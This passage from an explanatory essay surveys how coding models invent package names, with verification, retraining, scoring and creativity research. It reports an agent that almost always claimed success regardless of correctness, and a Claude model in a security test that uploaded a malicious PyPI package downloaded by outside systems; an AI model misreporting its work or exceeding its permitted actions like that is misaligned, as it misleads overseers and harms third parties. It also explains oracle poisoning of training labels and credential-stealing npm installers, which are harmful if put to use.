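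Compilers can give this kind of feedback earlier. A Java or Rust compiler rejects a call to a missing function even in code that rarely runs. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agent designs, the most common signal is whether the tests pass. Some systems also use fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and report those that crash it. One system in the survey has a model predict each step of the run instead of executing the code, and it predicts test results on simple Python exercises with over 98% precision. This approach is less promising for invented packages, because the model's predictions rely on the same memory that produced the name.

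Agents can also be wrong about their surroundings, for instance by trying to edit a file that doesn't exist. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a checker that works out the conditions a command needs to succeed and tests them before the command runs. Agents corrected 95% of the invalid commands it warned them about, and tasks took about 16% less time. *Names Can Hurt* applies a similar idea to packages. Its agent extracts the package names from each answer and has a trained classifier label them. If the classifier flags a name, the model tries again at a higher temperature, and a second model takes over if that fails. A higher temperature makes the model less likely to repeat the same wrong name but more likely to invent others.

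Software companies now write documentation specifically for this loop. Clerk (2026), which makes login tools for websites, offers its instructions as skills that a developer can install with one command. When the developer then asks an agent to add a sign-in form, the agent has Clerk's own guidance to work from. Running the form shows whether the agent's code works.

### Proofs that a computer checks

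The same loop can be much stricter in mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, each step has to follow from the rules of logic or from results already proved. Lean reports an unknown name if a model cites a theorem that isn't in the library, and rejects the step if the theorem exists but doesn't justify it. A small program called the kernel makes the final check, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

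Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had an existing proof to guide them, but there was no complete Lean version to copy.

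This is strong evidence against the claim that a system without inventions can only search and quote. The models could propose any intermediate result and give it any name. Lean restricted only what the system accepted, so no false step could survive in the finished proof, however many the agents tried.

Lean checks that a proof matches its statement, but people must check that the statement is the right one. If someone typed 4 in place of *n* in Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean would accept a proof of a far easier theorem that Fermat proved. The statement of a famous theorem is short enough for mathematicians to inspect. Most software has no formal statement of what it should do. The tutor who wants a list of pupils whose marks are slipping has only a sentence in English and perhaps a few examples.

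### Mistakes that cause no error

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents? (2026)* describes an agent that operated business software by writing code. When the agent used a bad import or a wrong field name, the code raised an error that the agent could fix. But the agent also made up a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, and the code that followed this rule ran without errors. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its work was correct.

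Tests catch such mistakes only if somebody thought to check for them. If the tutor's program wrongly lists pupils whose marks have risen, it will still pass a test that only checks whether it prints a list. An agent can write more tests, but it may build the same misunderstanding into them.

Unnoticed mistakes matter more in long projects. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They finished fewer than two in five chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The agents built on verified agent code nearly as well as on human code, so the failures came mainly from uncaught errors. When asked to review code, agents could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code.

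### Harm during installation

Running the code may be the most dangerous way to check for an invented package. When an agent gets a `ModuleNotFoundError`, an obvious next step is to install the missing package. If a slopsquatter has registered the name, the error disappears, and the tests may pass too.

A malicious package can run code during installation, before the program uses it. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* describes at least seven npm packages, some published in June 2026, whose names imitated AI tools from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Their installation scripts collected login details for code projects and cloud services. The packages had about 20,000 downloads. Testing after installation is too late to prevent this, so an agent has to check a package before installing it, preferably in an isolated environment that holds no passwords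 or keys.

Sophos, a security company, describes an incident in which a Claude model was the attacker. During a security test, the model found a document that told developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. The model then registered an account on the real PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under that name. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems outside the test downloaded it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to analyse them. During that hour, a lookup on PyPI would have shown that the package existed.

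## Retraining models to invent less or to decline

A registry check has to run every time a model names a package, and it helps only the people who use one. Retraining changes the model's weights so that it invents fewer names or declines when it doesn't know one. But the model's other abilities depend on the same weights, so retraining can make them worse.

### Fine-tuning on real packages

Spracklen and colleagues measured most clearly how much coding ability models lose in retraining. They took the package lists from their main experiment, removed the invented names, and fine-tuned two small models on the remaining 560,000 examples. They tested both models before and after fine-tuning on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

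| Model | Invented, per mention | After fine-tuning | HumanEval score | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.14% | 2.66% | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.28% | 10.27% | 19.6% | 16.4% |

The fine-tuned DeepSeek model had a lower hallucination rate than any of the 16 original models in the study, but it solved only half as many exercises as before. CodeLlama's score, which was already low, fell by about a sixth.

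The training examples suggest a simple cause for this result. Each one paired a question or a program with a list of packages, so the models practised writing lists but not programs, and fine-tuning often weakens skills that the new examples don't use. HumanEval exercises also rarely need a package, so a model that had only become more careful about package names should have scored about the same. The result would also be expected if useful code and invented names came from one inseparable ability, but that explanation is less simple.

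The paper doesn't report fine-tuning a model on the same lists with the invented names left in, which would have tested this explanation. If that model's score had dropped just as far, the cause would have been the lists and not the removal of invented names. The paper does note that the original models with the lowest rates of invented packages also scored highest on code quality, so a model can invent few packages and still write good code.

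### Adaptive Unlearning

A method from May 2026 treats the package names in an answer separately from the text around them. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call it Adaptive Unlearning. The model answers programming requests and lists the packages it would use. Software then looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list and gives every token one of three labels. The paper calls these labels masks, but they don't block tokens as the masks in constrained decoding do:

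- Mask 1 marks the tokens of real package names, and training makes them more likely.
- Mask 2 marks the tokens of invented names, and training makes them less likely.
- Mask 0 marks everything else, such as code and punctuation, and training keeps it close to what the model wrote before.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For real names and the surrounding text, the loss of a token with probability *p* is −log *p*, which falls as the token becomes more likely. For invented names, let *r* be the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is then

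log(1 + *r*ᵝ),

where *β* sets the strength of the suppression. With *β* = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. It is down to 0.10 when the token has become ten times less likely and to 0.01 when it has become a hundred times less likely, so training gains almost nothing by pushing further. An older method, gradient ascent, reduces log *p* itself. This has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing until it damages the rest of the model.

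The full loss adds the three parts, with a weight of 1.25 for invented names and 1 for each of the others. In one example, the request was for a web framework that supports two Python standards, WSGI and ASGI. The model at first favoured packages named `wsgi` and `asgi`, which the method's lookup classed as invented. During training, their probabilities fell towards zero, while those of the real names `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose to nearly 1.

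Training on a fixed set of requests could teach a model to avoid inventions only in those requests. The method therefore replaces a request with a reworded version once the model's answers no longer contain invented packages, or after five rounds of new answers. The model itself rewords the original request, keeping the task and the packages required for it. Without rewording, more than 10% of package mentions in the test were still invented. Six rewordings per request reduced this to 3.9%, but ten reduced it only to 6.3%.

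The model also has to train on each batch of answers several times before it writes new ones. With a single pass per batch, the rate stayed at 13.8%.

The researchers tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 16 billion:

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 16B before | 16B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, per mention | 21.23% | 2.56% | 27.75% | 6.13% |
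| HumanEval | 66.5% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.2% |
| Average of four coding tests | 67.0% | 68.6% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The smaller model invented 88% fewer packages per mention and did slightly better on the coding tests. The larger one invented 78% fewer but scored about four points lower on the tests. The researchers suspect this is because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its weights for each token, which spreads the training unevenly, but they didn't test this.

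An early version of the method gave no training signal to the tokens outside package names, and the model's coding ability dropped severely. Adding a signal for those tokens fixed the problem. Even gradient ascent reduced the smaller model's rate of invented package names to 7.2% and left its coding average practically unchanged. So training can remove most of a model's invented package names while preserving its ability to program, and the large drop in coding ability in the 2024 experiment probably came from how the researchers trained the models.

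### How far the rest of the model changes

Coding tests cover only some of what a model does. To measure other changes, the researchers compared the models' token probabilities before and after training with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*ₙₑ𝓌 log(*p*ₙₑ𝓌 / *p*ₒₗ𝒹).

*D* is zero if the probabilities have not changed. If two tokens had a probability of 50% each and now have 90% and 10%, *D* is 0.37.

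For the smaller model, *D* was 0.08 on code, 1.42 on package recommendations and 0.99 on ordinary instructions. The paper concludes that the effect is confined to package names, but the model's responses to ordinary instructions shifted about 70% as much as its package recommendations. The paper doesn't test whether those responses got worse.

The 88% was measured on 40 test requests that ChatGPT had produced by rewording the 20 training requests. It therefore shows that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but not whether it extends to new tasks. The method could also make real names less likely if they share tokens with invented ones. For example, making `google-protobuf` less likely could also make `google-auth` less likely, because both start with `google`. The paper acknowledges this kind of problem but doesn't measure it.

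### Editing a small part of the model

BOUND, the model-editing method that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, changes only the five weight matrices that most affect the score *R*, the model's leaning towards invented names. It leaves these matrices as they are and adds a small correction to each. If a matrix *W* turns an input *h* into *Wh*, the edited model computes

*Wh* + 2*BAh*,

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices that training adjusts. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its *A* and *B* together hold only 65,536. The corrections for a whole model take up less than a megabyte, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy, and the edit takes under two minutes.

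Besides encouraging real names and suppressing invented ones, the training keeps the model's predictions on related prompts close to the original.

Each edit used 50 requests. The researchers then tested the edited models on 409 to 934 other requests, all chosen because the original model had invented a package in more than half of its attempts. On these, the share of package mentions that were invented fell from 44% to 15%, averaged over three models. HumanEval scores fell by about 1.4 points for two models and rose by 0.6 for the third.

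The improvement was much smaller when the models wrote programs instead of recommending packages, with the rate falling only from 26% to 23%. The researchers suggest this is because models writing programs usually invent packages in imports, which are less directly related to the training examples. This is a serious limitation for programmers, who ask for code more often than for lists of packages.

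The researchers also tried full fine-tuning on the same 50 requests. The table shows what happened when the models had to write `pip install` commands for 100 unseen requests. The first figure is the share of package mentions that were invented, and the second is the share of answers that named at least one real package.

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | BOUND |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 30% / 63% | 25% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
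| Qwen3 | 36% / 60% | 0% / 0.05% | 21% / 60% |
| Llama 3.1 | 35% / 66% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 77% |

Full fine-tuning brought the rate of invented packages to zero in two of the models because they had practically stopped naming packages. BOUND has the same weakness if it only trains models to suppress names. Without the part that encourages real packages, the share of recommendations with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%. Both failures would look like successes if a study reported only the rate of invented packages. Even the share with a real package is a generous measure, because it counts any package that exists, whether or not it suits the task.

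### Attackers who register names before the training

Both methods use PyPI to decide which names are real. If an attacker registers `google-protobuf` before training starts, the lookup succeeds, so Adaptive Unlearning gives the name mask 1 and makes the model more likely to recommend it. If the developers test the model with the same list, the name also counts as a correct answer. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning, where the oracle is the source that labels names as real or invented. They warn that nothing in the training would reveal the poisoning.

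PyPI can delete a malicious package once somebody reports it, but if a model has learned to recommend the package's name, the model will keep doing so until its developers retrain it.

This is unlikely to happen often by accident, since only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study were registered within six months. An attacker could make it more likely by registering the names that models repeat most often.

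BOUND counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training cut-off, so a name that an attacker registers later still counts as invented. The rule also treats new, legitimate packages as invented, but this does little harm because the model can't have learned about them. The rule doesn't help if the attacker registered the name before the cut-off, perhaps after seeing an older model invent it.

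Spracklen told *Communications of the ACM* that developers should fine-tune models on known good packages. Someone then has to decide which packages are good. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can give a malicious package convincing documentation and a GitHub project, which may fool even a careful developer.

### Why tests reward guessing

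Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. The usual test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help, and training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess. Coding tests are scored the same way. SWE-bench, for example, asks models to fix real software bugs and marks each attempt as right or wrong.

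They propose that the question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 30% sure loses 1.8.

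Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about which package does a particular job. Both answer 60 correctly. On the remaining 40, one model guesses and gets 8 right, while the other declines to answer.

| Scoring | Model that guesses | Model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68 | 60 |
| Threshold 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 | 36 | 60 |
| Threshold 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 | −28 | 60 |
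| Threshold 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 | −220 | 60 |

The ordinary test ranks the guessing model first, although it would give its user 32 invented or wrong packages. Kalai and colleagues want the thresholds added to the main tests that companies already compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little effect if all the others still rewarded guessing.

Stating the threshold matters because the right balance depends on the use. A programmer who checks every package can accept a low threshold, while an agent that installs packages by itself needs a high one. But the rule only helps if the model can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to `google-protobuf` will answer at every threshold in the table, even if that name is wrong.

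AI companies now publish figures on hallucination. According to Spracklen and colleagues, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 in 2025 emphasised improvements of 45% to 80% on tests of factual accuracy. They also report that Google's Gemini 3 had a hallucination rate of 88% on a subset of questions, where it answered confidently instead of deferring. Neither figure measures how often models invent packages, and Churilov found no comparable improvement in that rate.

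### Requests for packages that don't exist

A request for a fictional package is a simple test of whether a model declines when it should. Dasu and colleagues included many such requests in their test of 17 open models. When they asked for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that nobody has published, 16 of the models responded as if it existed. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest, supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

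Across all 270 requests, the models declined or pointed out the problem in 31% of their responses. In another 15% they gave a sound answer without declining, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. The rest were hallucinated. For fictional software, the share of hallucinated responses depended on the type of name:

| Fictional item in the request | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
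| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Python module | 63% | 50% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Each row covers only 6 to 20 requests, so small differences mean little. The researchers didn't test closed models such as Claude or GPT-5, which may decline more often.

The researchers also tested for the opposite mistake, refusing a reasonable request. They wrote 91 control requests by changing an impossible one just enough to make it possible, for example by replacing a fictional crate with a real one. Only one of the 1,547 responses was a wrongful refusal, so these models could decline far more often before unnecessary refusals became a noticeable problem.

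The controls may make this look easier than it is, because a model is likely to recognise a well-known crate. Real packages that weren't in its training data, such as a company's private tools or a library published last month, are harder because the model can't tell them from fictional ones. A model that declined every unfamiliar name would refuse to use `load_exam_results()`, even if the user had written it, unless the file was in the prompt.

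In 19% of the hallucinated responses, the model's output included a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still gave the code. The share was 29% for the three models that hallucinated least and 4% for the two oldest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a coding tool could hold back the code when the output includes such a warning, or prompt the model to assess whether the request is possible before prompting it for a program.

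The wording of the request seems to matter too. Models hallucinated in 64% of their responses when the user asked for an example for "our internal docs", but in 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each task was worded only one way, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

Longer reasoning helped one model, MiniMax-M3, but sometimes kept it from answering. The model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, had the lowest overall hallucination rate, 23%, but it still went along with half of the requests for fictional npm packages and Rust crates. On 28 of the 361 requests, including 8 of the 91 controls, it used up its allowance of 16,384 tokens without answering. With eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of those 28. The count of wrongful refusals leaves out these missing answers, although a user with a reasonable request would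 get no help either way.

### What a low rate per response can hide

Declining can make a model look more reliable than it is. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest hallucination rate per response but the highest per mention. Churilov ran it at minimal reasoning effort to save money, and it declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the questions.

A model that declined half of its questions at random would halve its hallucination rate per response without getting any better at naming packages. Its rate per mention would stay the same, because responses without packages don't count toward it. The last column below corrects for declined questions by dividing the rate per response by the share of questions the model answered.

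| Model | Declined | Invented, per response | Invented, per answered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini drops from first place to third. Its high rate per mention suggests that it declined the wrong questions, but its results varied with the source of the questions. On questions from Stack Overflow, it had the lowest rates of the five models, 1.5% of mentions for older topics and 1.8% for those popular in 2023. On questions written by a language model, its rates were 5.4% and 6.3%, and no other model's were higher. The overall rate depends on the share of package mentions that came from each set. If GPT-5.4-mini declined mostly Stack Overflow questions, its overall rate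 would rise because more of its mentions would come from the set where every model invents more.

Some of the declined questions may not have needed code, since Spracklen and colleagues deliberately left such questions in the Stack Overflow set. Churilov also didn't run the model at a higher reasoning effort, which might have led it to decline fewer questions. Checking whether it declined the right ones would require making it answer the roughly 12,600 it skipped and counting how many of the packages it names exist.

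## What fewer inventions cost in variety and originality

A coding test counts correct answers, so it doesn't measure how varied those answers are. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model that solved half as many HumanEval exercises as before had lost ability. A model could also keep its score while giving every user much the same program. That loss of variety is closer to what people fear when they say a model can't be creative without hallucinating.

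Suppose a model writes the tutor's program for finding pupils with slipping marks 20 times. People use "creativity" for three different properties of the result:

- Randomness is how often the software picks a token other than the model's favourite. Temperature controls it.
- Variety is how many of the 20 programs really differ from one another.
- Originality is how far a program differs from what people have already written. It's only worth something if the program works.

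A model can have one of these without the others. Random sampling may produce 20 programs that differ only in their variable names. At temperature 0 the model should write the same program 20 times, but that program may be one that nobody had written before.

### Temperature and the range of packages

Most models run at a temperature between 0.7 and 1 by default. When Spracklen and colleagues varied the setting, the OpenAI models invented only slightly more packages at 1 than at 0. The rate rose steeply above 1, although even at the maximum of 2, GPT-4 invented only 8.9% of its packages, less than a third of GPT-3.5's rate. Lowering the temperature from an ordinary setting therefore prevents few inventions in these models, which is consistent with how often they repeat the same invented name.

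The paper describes temperature as a trade-off between hallucination and creativity, but its experiment measured only hallucination. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured variety by counting programs that ran and gave different results. Three Llama 3.1 models did worse on this measure at very low temperatures, where a model repeats itself, and at very high ones, where it writes code that doesn't run. Past a certain point, more randomness reduces useful variety as well as reliability.

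Spracklen and colleagues also found that models that named more distinct packages had higher hallucination rates. They suggest that models should keep to a smaller list of well-known packages when they write code. This evidence for a trade-off between variety and accuracy is weaker than it seems, because the count appears to include invented packages. If two models name the same 1,000 real packages and one also invents 500, that model has the higher count and the higher hallucination rate, even though it names no more real packages than the other. Counting only distinct real packages would be a better test.

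Keeping to well-known packages would still have a drawback, since a user with an unusual problem may need an obscure one. Package Utility, the measure that Djire and colleagues proposed, would reflect part of this drawback because it penalises a model for leaving out suitable packages.

### Three defences and two creativity tests

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off more directly. They measured the creativity of open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, with and without each of three methods for reducing hallucination. Two were retrieval and DoLa, both of which Djire and colleagues later tested against invented packages. The third, Chain of Verification, has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and revise.

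The programming test was NeoCoder, a set of 199 competition problems with about 30 human solutions each. The prompts ban up to five programming techniques, one after another, to push the model away from the usual solution. NeoCoder has two scores. The convergent score is the share of solutions that pass all the tests and avoid the banned techniques. For the divergent score, another model lists the set *T* of techniques in each solution, and the software compares it with the set *H* of techniques in the human solutions:

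divergent score = (number of techniques in *T* but not in *H*) / (number of techniques in *T*).

If a solution uses five techniques and one of them appears in no human solution, it scores 20%.

In the other test, CS4, a model must write stories that satisfy up to 39 requirements, and the divergent score measures how rarely a story repeats sequences of words. The researchers ran every experiment three times at temperature 1. The table shows the approximate range of changes in the divergent scores, compared with the same model without the method.

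| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly below zero | −8% to −2% |

The researchers had expected all three methods to make the models less creative. Only DoLa did so consistently, and its effect on programming was tiny. The largest gain came from Chain of Verification with the smallest model. A relative gain of 12.5% would raise a score of 20% to 22.5%. The convergent scores hardly changed with any method.

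This is useful evidence against a general trade-off, but it has large gaps. The researchers didn't measure how much each method reduced hallucination on these tasks, so it's unknown how much creativity is lost for a given reduction. DoLa may not reduce invented names at all, since Djire and colleagues found that it made them more common. Competition problems also rarely require outside packages. The researchers suspect that retrieval had little effect because their search returned tutorials that didn't help with the problems.

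A solution also doesn't have to work to get a high divergent score for programming. *CreativityPrism* (2025) tested 17 models on NeoCoder, and 14 of them had a convergent score of zero. Eleven had a divergent score above 0.9 out of 1, including Mistral 7B, a small model that scored 1 despite a convergent score of zero. Banerjee and colleagues may therefore have partly measured unusual code that fails.

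They also looked into why DoLa might reduce creativity. The early layers, which DoLa subtracts from the late ones, were better at predicting whether an answer would get a high divergent score. So the team strengthened the five layers most linked to creativity and weakened the five least linked to it. This raised the divergent scores of Llama and Qwen models without lowering their convergent scores. The paper doesn't report whether the change also produced more invented functions.

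### Variety lost after pretraining

A base model, which has only been pretrained, just continues text. Companies turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually includes training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Many researchers have found that post-training makes a model's answers more alike, an effect similar to the mode collapse in the theorems but milder.

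In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of variety across versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change over 15 tasks as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Example answers | Answer pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
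|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Training on example answers written by only two other models removed most of Think's variety. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it lost less variety at that stage. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't bring the variety back.

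Some of the lost variety was no loss to the user. Suppose a base model gets eight of its 16 answers wrong, each in a different way. If training eliminates those mistakes, the answers become more alike even though the correct ones are as varied as before. The researchers therefore measured variety again among the correct answers only. This shows how much of the drop was a real narrowing:

| Task | Share of the drop that remained among correct answers |
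|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming exercises) | Under 10% |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 38% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57% to 64% |
| Instructions with a required format | 83% |

On the programming tasks, most of the lost variety was in mistakes. But short exercises leave little room for different solutions, so a larger project might show more narrowing. The structure of the code gives some reason for concern. On a scale from 0 (identical structure) to 1 (nothing in common), Think's correct HumanEval programs differed by 0.53 on average. The paper compares this with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but that figure comes from MBPP, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

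Less variety can also mean fewer correct answers when a model gets several attempts. Think solved 87.7% of the HumanEval exercises on a single attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct reached 98.2% and Think 95.7%, because Think's extra attempts were mostly the same program. Rewarding a model for passing tests also seems to reduce variety. On programming tasks, the RL-Zero model trained on code kept 90% of the base model's variety, while the one trained on general tasks kept all of it. Developers who use tests as a training reward may end up with fewer kinds of good program, which doesn't happen if they only use the tests to reject bad ones.

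Karouzos and colleagues also cite a finding by Wright and colleagues (2026) that language models give less varied output than a basic web search. Karpathy's remark that a search engine "has the creativity problem" therefore makes more sense for originality than for variety, since a search returns only existing pages, but many different people wrote them.

Shypula and colleagues gave models more freedom than a short exercise does. Each of their 108 prompts specified only an input format, such as a list of entries with four numbers each, and asked for any function that would process it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. The researchers counted a program only if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, so one that called the nonexistent `np.linear_regression` would not count. They considered two programs different if their results differed on at least one input.

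Models trained on people's preferences produced more distinct working programs than base models or models trained only on example answers. But among the working programs, they had more duplicates than the models trained only on examples. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model writes 8 working programs of 7 kinds and another writes 24 of 15 kinds. The second repeats itself more but still offers about twice as many kinds. The preference-tuned models' code was also more uniform in wording and structure, which matters less to someone who wants a program that does something different.

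The study used older models from the Llama 2 and 3.1 families, and it didn't test whether the programs did anything useful. But it shows that training that reduces failures can increase the variety a user actually gets.

### New and correct at once

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each solution's correctness by its novelty. Correctness is 1 if the solution passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and novelty measures how far its text and structure are from existing solutions. A program that fails because it calls an invented function therefore scores zero, as does an exact copy of an existing solution. Some tasks require the model to combine programs from different fields, and others ban the methods used in earlier solutions.

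The researchers tried two ways of making models more creative. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, repeatedly varies a candidate and keeps the versions that do best, and here it worked on the prompts. The other method adds a fixed direction to the model's internal state, calculated from the difference between ordinary prompts and evolved ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on the combination tasks:

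| Method | Solved | Novelty | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 9.2% | 1.56 | 0.168 |
| AlphaEvolve | 10.8% | 1.53 | 0.175 |
| AlphaEvolve and added direction | 11.5% | 1.57 | 0.193 |

AlphaEvolve alone raised correctness but slightly lowered novelty, while adding the direction raised both. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a stronger model, AlphaEvolve alone slightly raised both correctness and novelty, increasing the share solved from 36.4% to 39.0% and novelty from 1.64 to 1.66.

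As Qwen2.5 models grew from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, they solved more tasks, but the novelty of their solutions fell or levelled off. Their creativity score rose only because more of the solutions worked. Wang and colleagues think that larger models fit the common patterns in their training data more closely and so write more standard code. This helps most programmers, because standard code is easier to maintain.

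*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) covers newer models, six of which each ran 100 rounds of experiments on a machine-learning task. GPT-5.5 had the highest score for the value of its ideas (0.28) and the lowest on one measure of novelty (0.22), while Kimi K3 had the lowest value (0.22) and the highest novelty (0.48). On another measure of novelty, the two models tied at 0.96. With only six models and such different results from the two novelty measures, the study is weak evidence on whether more valuable ideas tend to be less novel.

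*CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested models outside programming by asking them for unusual connections between people, films, genes and other things. One example links the actor Dakota Johnson to a fantasy film through her former stepfather, Antonio Banderas. A chain scores zero if any link is false, and a list of chains scores higher if they differ from one another. The strongest models scored best, so their greater knowledge didn't stop them from finding unusual links. Telling models to be creative helped only a little.

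### Inventions that people made real

Sometimes an invention is a good idea. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into interactive scores that users can play and edit. In 2025 its co-founder Adrian Holovaty noticed that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, a way of typing guitar music as plain text. ChatGPT had been telling users to import the text into Soundslice to hear it, a feature Soundslice did not have. The company decided to build it. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, writes that he was happy to help people but felt forced into it by misinformation.

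Other developers have changed their APIs in the same way. Instant, which makes a database, used `tx.update` for both adding and changing records. Models kept writing `tx.create` for new records, so the company added it, according to Niki in *Gaslight-driven development*. Steve Yegge went further with Beads, a command-line tool for coding agents. He says he watched what agents tried and added it, to "make their hallucinations real, over and over", until nearly every guess worked (quoted in Willison, 2026). Beads now has more than 100 subcommands, many with several alternative spellings.

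These cases show that a wrong guess can reveal what users expect. A programmer who guesses wrong usually reads the manual and tells nobody, as Niki points out, whereas a model's guess is easy to observe. But `tx.create` is useful because it is conventional. Niki thinks models suggest it because they have seen so many other APIs, and adds that the method fails for anyone making something new and unique. So the example is better evidence of models' grasp of convention than of their originality.

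There are also very few such cases. Holovaty knew of no earlier one in July 2025, and developers are more likely to write about a guess they adopted than about the many they ignored. Nobody has checked how many of the package names that Spracklen and colleagues collected describe software worth writing. People who make an invention real may also mean harm, as slopsquatters do when they register an invented package name, which is much the same thing as Yegge does.

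The good ideas didn't depend on the falsehood either. ChatGPT could have told users that Soundslice didn't accept tablature but that the feature would be useful. The suggestion would have been just as original, and nobody would have created an account for a feature that didn't exist.

### Real parts and new names

Most new programs, like the tutor's, are new because of how they combine real parts, so they don't need any new names from outside. Correcting `descending=True` to `ascending=False` doesn't reduce the number of programs a model can write with `sort_values`. This argument against the supposed trade-off works well for people who use libraries, but less clearly for people who design them, because choosing new names is part of their job.

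Suppose the tutor wants to reuse the program and asks a model to turn it into a small library:

```python
def slipping(marks, floor):
    by_pupil = marks.sort_values("week").groupby("pupil")["mark"]
    fell = by_pupil.last() < by_pupil.first()
    return fell[fell & (by_pupil.mean() > floor)].index.tolist()

slipping(marks, floor=63)      # works
slipping(marks, minimum=63)    # hallucination
```

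The model made up both `slipping` and `floor`, but neither is hallucinated, because the definition creates them. `minimum` would be a good name too, but the definition doesn't contain it. As with `isPalindrome`, a list of permitted names written in advance would block correct code, whereas a check on the finished program would reject only `minimum`.

Some developers already use models to find names. *Solving the hardest problem in computer science with LLMs* (Bhagwat, 2025) describes how Mastra, which makes a framework for building agents, asks Claude to design parts of its API. Claude suggests five or six approaches. One or two usually stand out, and the engineers refine those. The post is the company's own account and contains no measurements, but the method carries little risk of hallucinated code because nobody calls a suggested function until an engineer has written it.

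In a harder test, *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, 2026) gave coding agents 15 descriptions of what a library should be able to do and left the design to them. Three other agents, based on models from different families, then wrote programs with the finished libraries. On 11 of the 15 tasks, the designing agents arrived at the same main concepts as the library that people had written for real use, so freedom to choose names led mostly to familiar designs. This may show good judgement, or the agents may have remembered the human library from training.

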